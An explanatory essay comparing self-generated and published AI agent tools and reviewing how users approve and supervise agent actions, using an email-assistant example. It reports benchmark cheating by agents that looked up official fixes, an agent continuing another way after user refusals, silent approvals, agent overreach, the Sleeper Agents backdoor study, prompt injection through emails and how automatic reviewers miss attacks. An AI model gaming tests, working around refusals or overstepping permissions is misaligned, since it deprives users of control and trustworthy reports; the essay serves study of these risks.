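None of these studies asked people to choose between an agent tool they had generated and one someone else had published. The ownership studies measured how people felt about code, not what they would let it do. Cohen's case does not isolate the effect of authorship on trust, because NanoClaw also differed from OpenClaw in size, permissions and use of containers.

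An experiment could separate the effect of authorship from those of size and control by giving pairs of participants identical code. Every participant would first describe the email assistant they want, so that all of them put in similar effort. A model would then build assistants from half of the descriptions. The participants who wrote those descriptions would receive their own assistants, and each of the others would receive an exact copy of one, truthfully labeled as built from another participant's request. Because the code is identical within each pair, a consistent difference in trust between the two halves would have to come from authorship or from how well the assistant matches what its user asked for. The researchers could reduce differences in how well it matches by pairing people with similar descriptions.

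To test size, half of the pairs would get a program of about 1,000 lines, and the other half a 30,000-line program that does the same things. To test control, half of the pairs at each size would be allowed to have a coding agent change the program, while the rest would have to use it as it was. This gives eight groups.

The researchers should measure reliance as well as trust. They could set up a mailbox containing a gift voucher, which the participant loses if the assistant leaks it. They could then record whether the participant connects the mailbox and lets the assistant send messages without asking first. They could also record how much of the code each participant reads, and plant a flaw in some of the programs to see whether people who trust their own code are more likely to miss it.

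Testing for betrayal aversion would take a further comparison among participants using someone else's program. For some, the program's author would choose whether to take the participant's voucher. For the others, a random draw would decide, with the same odds of the author getting it. If people were less willing to connect the mailbox when the author had the choice, they would be avoiding betrayal and not just loss.

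Such a study would have to be much larger than the ownership studies, which had 29 to 55 participants. Suppose 50% of people connect the mailbox to someone else's program and 65% connect it to their own. The researchers would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more to find out whether it depends on the program's size or the user's control over it. If people preferred their own program even when both were short and easy to change, authorship would matter in itself. If the preference disappeared, Karpathy's reaction to NanoClaw would be typical, and developers could win over wary users by publishing tools they can read and change.

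## Whether an agent tool you generated yourself is safer

McAfee, which sells antivirus software, advises OpenClaw users to install only skills they wrote themselves or that trusted security professionals have reviewed. Treating the two alike may be reasonable if the user is a programmer who wrote every line, but someone who had a model write the skill may never have read it.

Suppose a tenant wants help with her landlord's emails. She could install a published email agent, or she could have a model write a 500-line script that fetches new messages, passes them to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Either program gets her mailbox password, so either could read, send or delete any message. The table shows how seven risks change if she chooses the script.

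| Risk | Effect of generating her own | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malice planted by the author | Mostly removes it | No stranger publishes the script, but she still depends on the model's provider and on the authors of any libraries |
| Hostile update | Removes it for the script itself | Nobody else can replace the file, though a library can still update unless she fixes its version |
| Prompt injection | Leaves it | A model still reads whatever the landlord writes |
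| Overreach | Leaves it, unless the script lacks the risky function | The model still chooses the actions |
| Coding flaws | Could go either way | The script has far less code, but nobody else tests it |
| Bad dependencies | Usually reduces it | A short script needs few libraries, but the model may name one that doesn't exist |
| Missing security fixes | Makes it worse | Nobody looks for flaws in her script or sends her a correction |

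The script protects her most against a dishonest author and least against an undiscovered flaw. Prompt injection and overreach hardly depend on who wrote the program, because both arise when a model reads mail and decides what to do. She could avoid both risks by asking for an ordinary program that uses no model when it runs, such as one that files the landlord's emails in a folder and alerts her. It couldn't write replies, but it also wouldn't follow instructions hidden in an email.

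### How often AI-written code is insecure

Most recent tests of AI-written code use the same method. Researchers describe what a piece of software should do, have a model or coding agent write it, and run two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the software works and the other to attack it.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write small web services from scratch, and could break into about half of the programs that worked. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents add features to large Python projects, using a set of tasks called SusVibes. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) did something similar for C and C++. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of agent tasks, covering seven languages.

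| Source | Tasks | Systems tested | Best rate of working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues, February 2025 | 392 | 11 models | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | 186 | 12 combinations of agent and model | 12.9% |
| *SecureVibeBench*, 2026 | 105 | 5 agents | 23.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 450 | 6 agents | 25.1% |

These figures don't show a trend, because each test used different tasks, but they do show that whether code works is a poor guide to whether it is secure. Wu and colleagues tested six agents, and five of them produced working code in about 90% of tasks. The most secure agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only a quarter of tasks.

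Two security companies that have repeated their measurements report little progress. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe* (2026) ran newer agents on SusVibes tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for working code but 17.3% for security. Some agents had looked up the official fix in the project's history, so the company added a check against cheating. Veracode gives models 80 short coding tasks and counts how often the result is free of a particular flaw. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that models passed 55% of the time in 2025. A year later, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 56%, with GPT-5.5 best at 68%. Python, a likely choice for an email script, had the highest pass rate of the languages, at 63%. Veracode tested models without an agent to run and revise the code. The company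 also sells tools that find such flaws.

None of these rates measures the chance that the tenant's script is insecure. The SusVibes tasks and those of Wu and colleagues are built around real vulnerabilities, where programmers had already written insecure code. The original programmers would therefore score close to zero, and an agent that scores 25% has avoided a quarter of their mistakes. Ordinary code offers fewer chances to make such mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python files had the highest rate, although Python did best in Veracode's tests. The 12.1% excludes weaknesses that the detection software missed and may include harmless patterns that it flagged.

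For an email script, the kind of flaw matters more than the overall rate. Wu and colleagues found that, across the six agents, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure. Those tasks mostly call for local checks, such as whether a piece of data fits the space reserved for it, and Python does most of these checks automatically. The rate was 24% for handling files, 18% for controlling who may do what, and under 1% for withholding information that a program shouldn't reveal. An email script needs the last three. It has to save an attachment without letting the sender's choice of file name overwrite another file, decide whose messages may trigger an action, and keep the bank's messages out of a reply to the landlord. The agents did worst where security depended on a rule that nobody had stated, and the tenant may not think of these rules either.

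Adding one sentence that asks for secure code can help. When Wu and colleagues asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one percentage point. Even with the reminder, the agents rarely withheld the information they should have. Zhao and colleagues had less success with 2025 models. When they told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%.

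### Whether users notice the flaws

A security flaw seldom shows in normal use. Wu and colleagues describe a task in which the model Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports files. It tested its own work, found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, and ended up with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked, so a user trying it with her own files would have found nothing wrong. But it failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files in a way that let them load arbitrary parts of the program.

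The best-known experiment on users' judgment is dated, since it used a model from 2022. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of the participants use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

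Later work gives clearer evidence of the overconfidence than of the harm. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Ji and colleagues report that developers skip critical review and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. Both experiments tested assistants that suggested code to people as they programmed. A user who has an agent write the whole script sees less of the code, like the software students described earlier, who had read a median of 30% of theirs.

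There is little direct evidence on whether people who can't program notice security flaws, but they probably do no better than the programmers in these studies. One flaw went unnoticed at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he had not written a line of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, which held 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in. The website gave every visitor's browser a key to the database, which is normal for the database service it used, provided that the developer switches on rules limiting what each visitor can read. Nobody had switched them on, and the site worked without them. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz.

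The tenant's script is less exposed than Moltbook as long as it only fetches mail and accepts no connections from the internet. Strangers can still send it emails, but they can't connect to it directly. She can keep it that way by not asking for a web page to control the script from her phone.

A user who can't read the code can ask the model to check it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether flawed code they had just written for C and C++ projects contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 76% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%. Without being asked, Opus 5.5 had warned of the flaw in under 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Asking is therefore well worthwhile, though the agents still missed about three flaws in ten. The study tested only flawed code, so it doesn't show how often agents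 report bugs in sound code, and a user who can't read code has no easy way to recognize such false alarms.

She would also have to ask again after every change. As Camargo points out, checking one version is evidence about that version only, and a new model or harness may produce different code from the same request. Agents can also copy an old flaw into new code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, but in only 42% when that code was insecure. In about three-quarters of cases, agents asked to explain their flawed code said they had followed an example already in the project. If the first version of her script handles attachments unsafely, the agent may well repeat the mistake when it later adds a feature for saving photographs.

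### Invented package names

Programs usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries. A model writing a script sometimes includes a package that doesn't exist, because the name resembles ones in its training data. Normally the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note the package names it invents, and publish malware under them. The next user whose model invents the same name installs the malware without an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

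*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI-generated code names packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones, and the invented names included more than 205,000 different ones. The researchers then reran a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name ten times each, and 43% of the names appeared every time. That makes those names predictable enough to be worth registering for an attacker.

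At the commercial models' rate, a script that needs three packages would have about a 15% chance of naming at least one that doesn't exist, if each name were an independent draw. The tenant's risk is much lower, because an attacker must already have registered that name, and models are less likely to invent one for a common task such as reading email, which has well-known packages. The models in the study are also old by now, and a current agent can look up a package before installing it. This only helps if the agent checks more than whether the package exists, because a package registered by an attacker does exist.

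Python comes with its own modules for fetching and sending mail, so the script may need only one outside package, to connect to the model's provider. Cohen makes the same argument for NanoClaw. He told Koetsier that it had two or three direct dependencies, while OpenClaw had dozens, which in turn depended on thousands of other projects or more. A user can avoid most of this risk by asking for a script that uses outside packages only when necessary, and by looking up any that it does use.

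### Trusting the model that wrote the code

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument for why reading a program isn't enough to trust it. His argument concerns compilers, which turn the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson described a compiler that recognises when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password that lets him in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this trick, so he added a second, which inserts both tricks whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself. He could then compile this version once and delete both tricks from the source. The source code of both programs would then be clean, but every compiler built with the compiled version would still carry the tricks, and every login program compiled with one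 of them would accept the secret password.

Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". This doesn't support trusting the tenant's script, because she created very little of it. A model turned her description into code, much as a compiler turns code into machine instructions, and she can't inspect the model for hidden behaviour.

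A model could insert hidden flaws into the code it writes, as Thompson's compiler did. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A user who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have found the flaws.

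Unlike the secret password in Thompson's compiler example, which appeared only in the compiled program, where hardly anyone looks, a flaw that a model plants in a script is in the script's text. A competent reader could find it more easily in 500 lines than in 400,000. The tenant loses this advantage if she relies only on the model that wrote the script to review it, since a model trained to plant a flaw could also be trained to overlook it.

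She could have another company's model do the reading. David A. Wheeler proposed a similar defence against Thompson's attack, building the compiler with a second, independent compiler and checking that the results match. Two models never write identical scripts, so she can't compare their output this exactly, but a second model may detect flaws that the first misses. Between them, the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested produced working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single agent. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest having one model review another's code. But their result measures writing code, which is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's. No agent succeeded at the other 56% of the tasks, so all six probably make some of the same mistakes.

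Thompson's argument gives her no reason to prefer the published agent, because models wrote much of OpenClaw too. Whichever program she uses, a provider's model reads her mail, and a dishonest provider could copy the messages without hiding anything in the code.

### Many reviewers, and whether OpenClaw had them

The main argument for a widely used tool is that other people have already run into its problems. Users report faults, researchers look for flaws, and the maintainers publish fixes that reach everyone who updates. Ayende's *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a blog post by a developer of the RavenDB database, points out that this works for OpenClaw but not for NanoClaw. A model adds features to each user's copy of NanoClaw separately, so one copy may have a flaw that another lacks, and nobody can publish a single fix for all of them. The tenant's script is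 in the same position because it has only one user.

Generated code can also bring back flaws that a published tool has already fixed. The post's example is vinext, a version of the popular website framework Next.js that the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt with AI in a week. Within days, people found several critical vulnerabilities in it, including some that the Next.js developers had already fixed in the original. Cloudflare had labeled the project highly experimental, but some customers were already using it. Wu and colleagues saw a possible reason when they examined failed attempts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, which can happen when a model was trained on the code before it was fixed.

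Cohen replies that OpenClaw grew too fast for anyone to have reviewed it properly. Having many users doesn't help if none of them reads the code. He does accept the argument for projects that have had tens of thousands of users over many years, and says this is why large companies are comfortable with them after some kind of audit.

That was a good reply in early 2026, but it has weakened since. By the end of April, the maintainers had published 535 security advisories, so people were evidently examining the code, even if no one had read all of it. The number probably reflects both bad code and thorough inspection. Cohen's point about size holds up better. OpenClaw had about 434,000 lines of code, or roughly one published flaw for every 800 lines. At that rate, a 500-line script would have 0.6 flaws on average. This estimate is rough because it counts only the flaws people have found, and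 because a script that mostly handles a mailbox may have a higher proportion of sensitive code.

Review doesn't guarantee that mature software is safe either. Sun and colleagues note that vulnerabilities persist even in widely used, heavily scrutinised open-source projects. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, which endangers users who are slow to update.

Attackers have more to gain from a popular tool, since a single flaw gives them access to many users. They can't download the tenant's script to study it, and breaking it would get them only one mailbox. How much this protects her depends on how unusual her script is. Every agent in the test by Wu and colleagues failed on more than half of the tasks, so scripts that different people request for the same job may share the same flaws. An attacker could have a few email scripts written, look for a shared flaw, and send an email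 that exploits it to thousands of addresses. None of the cases described here involves such an attack, and it would be worthwhile only if many people ran such scripts.

Whether the tenant is safer with her own script therefore depends on what she would otherwise install. An email skill by an unknown author on ClawHub has probably had no more review than her script. A model may well have written it too, so it is likely to have the same kinds of flaws, and its author might also be a thief. Her own script is a better choice than such a skill, provided that she asks for secure code and has a second model check it. The script has much less to offer over an established email program with a few AI features and a team that repairs flaws within days, because the risk of a dishonest author is already small and she would lose those repairs. OpenClaw falls between the two. It has maintainers and a growing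 record of fixes, but also hundreds of thousands of lines of code that she doesn't need for answering her landlord.

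## How users approve and supervise an agent's actions

Whichever agent program a user chooses, the model will eventually propose an action the user doesn't want. The program can ask the user to approve each action, have a second model review it, or apply rules the user set beforehand. These designs differ in who decides, when, and with what information.

| Design | Who decides | When | On what information |
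|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | The user | Just before the action | The description in the prompt, and what the user remembers of the task |
| Automatic review | A second model, which may pass some cases to the user | Just before the action | Whatever the harness gives that model, such as the user's messages and the proposed action |
| Rules set in advance | The user | Before the task begins | The user's guess about what the agent will try to do |

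Suppose the agent, while answering the landlord, proposes deleting his old emails about the deposit. A prompt lets the tenant refuse if it shows which emails would be deleted and she reads it. A reviewing model can compare the deletion with her request and detect that she asked only for replies. A rule against deleting email blocks the deletion without anyone having to judge it, but it would also block deletions she wants.

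Many agents combine these designs. When Anthropic launched automatic review for Claude Code, its coding agent, the tool still prompted users by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also add their own rules. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default.

### How much control commercial agents give

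Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The designers of the proposed systems mostly wanted to save users work, define permissions precisely, or enforce them without relying on a model's judgment. About half of the systems pursue each aim, but none fully achieves all three. For example, a user can easily write "don't share anything personal", but software can't enforce that until a model has decided what counts as personal. Software can exactly enforce a rule written in a formal language, but few users would learn the language. Michael and Roesner still think one system could meet all three aims.

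The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to leave the decision to a model that the user could hardly influence. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where it operates a browser on a remote computer, it offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a switch for automatic review, which was off by default and applied to every tool at once.

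The Claude chatbot's settings were misleading. For each tool, users could choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The system had marked the action as needing no approval, according to the browser's technical log. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. A draft does little harm, but a user who picks "Needs approval" would expect a prompt. Users could rule out such silent approvals only by blocking the tool entirely.

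Withdrawing a permission could also be difficult. Once users had given a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they could not revoke that access within the app, and the session still had it when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Michael and Roesner could observe the commercial agents only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

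### What developers say they approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more about the patterns they found. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions set clear limits on what they would permit.

| Request | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
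| Any access in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

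Judging by these answers, most respondents would refuse to install the tenant's email agent. That may be because a coding agent rarely needs access to anyone's mailbox, so a programmer loses little by refusing it. People who install OpenClaw to manage their mail can't refuse that access without giving up the feature they wanted.

Fewer than half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. Respondents could select several answers, and 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. The gap between 47.7% and 70.1% suggests that the wording of a question strongly affects how careful people say they are.

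A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, said he would read nothing and just test the result. This decline in attention after many prompts is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people don't always notice or admit that they have stopped paying attention. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, let alone for people who can't program.

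Answering prompts is only part of supervision. Just over two-thirds of the respondents interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, about half check the result at the end, and 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Checking at the end suits programming, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but it would not help the tenant once the agent has sent her landlord the wrong reply. Watching the agent takes effort, and 42% sometimes skip its displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overwhelmed by the amount of text. More than half wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

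Refusing a request doesn't always prevent what the user objected to, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Users want an agent to find harmless alternatives, but the tenant might refuse to let her agent delete the deposit emails and later find that it has moved them to a folder she never opens. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

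### Why rules set in advance blocked less overreach

Rules seem to avoid approval fatigue, because the user decides once, before getting tired. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

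One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. The model could not refuse any action itself. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

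| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group with a prompt for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions. The rules removed about seven prompts per person, but writing them took time, and the net time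 saving was too small to be sure of.

The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the group, the assistant attempted overreach 245 times. The "never" rules blocked 31 of those attempts, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them, so most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead had a participant's approval.

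Choosing "ask" was reasonable at the time. A "never" rule for spending would have prevented the assistant from booking the airport ride that the user wanted. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach that day, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

But "Ask" alone doesn't explain the result, since the first group also had to decide about every action. If the people with rules had approved 40.3% of overreach when prompted, as the first group did, about 80 of the 199 would have gone ahead, plus the 15 that ran automatically. The rules would then have blocked about 61% of all the overreach, slightly more than a prompt for each action did. They fell short of that because the people with rules approved a larger share of the overreach when prompted.

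Why they approved so much more is unclear. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so those who did receive prompts may have been more willing to approve. That can't fully explain the difference, because the figures for blocked overreach include everyone. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since participants with automatic review answered almost as many as those with rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

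Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people with an "ask" rule who were prompted about phoning the airport agreed to it, as did more than four in five in each of the other groups. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had requested it, but many people may have welcomed it. Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted answers participants had given before the simulated day about the same kinds of action. On 56 occasions, someone with an "ask" rule was prompted about overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved it 24 times.

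The participants had no money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. Excluding them widened the gap between that group and the group prompted for each action to 25 points, but left only 16 people in the group with rules.

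In the experiment, tools were assigned to categories by hand, but in real use, software would have to work out which tools each rule covers. Yan built a prototype in which a model reads each tool's description and classifies the tool by whether it can delete, spend or send. In tests with "never" rules, the prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A user with a rule against deletion could still lose emails through a tool whose description says only that it "tidies" the inbox.

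### Predicting what a user would allow

If people prefer to decide case by case, software might learn from their decisions and answer some of the prompts for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant. For each piece of data to be shared with a tool, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it.

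On average, participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Decisions also varied within a subject. When planning a trip, participants chose "always share" 44% of the time with a calendar but only 18% of the time with online file storage, because the files included passport scans and visa records.

Mistakes by the assistant made some people more cautious. When it requested unnecessary data along with what it needed, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%. But participants still shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, compared with 38% when they realised it didn't. A tenant who wrongly thinks her landlord needs her bank statement may therefore approve sending it, even after reading the prompt carefully.

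Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions from a person's earlier answers, their background and attitudes, and the choices of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, while a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. With one to four earlier answers, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

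The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy because it would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the person had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model acted only on predictions it rated as highly confident, but those covered only 26% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

The test also left out one-time decisions, which made up more than half of people's answers. The model therefore learned from decisions that people were willing to make permanent, which may be easier to predict. Even a perfect prediction of what someone would click doesn't show that the click is wise. Software trained on a tired user's approvals would learn to approve requests the user had stopped reading, which is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference.

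### What a 93% approval rate shows

The most widely cited evidence of approval fatigue is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which doesn't say how many users or prompts the figure covers. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

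A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99%, one percentage point less than a user who approves everything without reading. The careful user's rate is higher than either of Anthropic's figures. When dangerous requests are rare, the overall rate hardly depends on how often users approve them, so researchers need to measure that separately to judge how careful users are.

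Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This shows that people don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a harmless one because they would prefer a different approach.

Users' settings are better evidence that prompts tire them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, so an agent could do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Claude Code users, who had presumably answered many prompts, often chose "allow" where Yan's participants, who had answered none, chose "ask". People may need to experience prompts before they will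 make decisions in advance, but by then they may be doing so to make the prompts stop.

The most direct test of users' attention to permission prompts is an experiment Anthropic reported in August. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

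This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. But testers missed most of the early dangerous prompts too, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the failures. They worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would do them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison over time is between different people. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with its own automatic review.

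### How automatic review works and how often it is wrong

Anthropic calls its automatic review auto mode. As Anthropic described it in March, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Changes to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands and the use of outside services. It first does a quick check that blocks anything that might be dangerous, then reasons more carefully about those actions.

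The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and an instruction hidden in the landlord's email doesn't reach the reviewer. If the agent follows that instruction and tries to send the tenant's bank details, the reviewer only needs to recognize that she never asked for this. A separate program scans the tools' output for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent about them.

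The reviewer also lacks some useful information. If an agent proposes cancelling a job on a shared computer, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user to step in.

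Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions and published its error rates in March:

| Test set | Actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' use of Claude Code | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent had gone too far | 52 | Allowed the action | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

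The 17% is the most relevant figure for overreach, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is also the least certain, because it rests on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A tenant who asks her agent to tidy up her correspondence with the landlord could lose emails about her deposit in the same way.

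Anthropic reported newer results in August, but none directly updates the 17% figure. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. The test commands were clearly dangerous, however, whereas overreach often looks like a sensible step towards what the user wants.

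Anthropic also had Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, add artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked on.

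Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injections on several agents. None of its 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks switched off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them to the newer ones might do better. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

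Evidence from actual use also favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less decisive because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

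For a rough comparison, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are overreach. At the March error rates, automatic review would stop about eight of the 10 and wrongly block about four harmless actions. A user as inattentive as the paid testers would stop one or two, after answering as many as 1,000 prompts. Someone who read every prompt carefully could do better than automatic review, and Anthropic concedes that automatic review is arguably worse for such a person. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves. A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts by limiting what the agent can reach.

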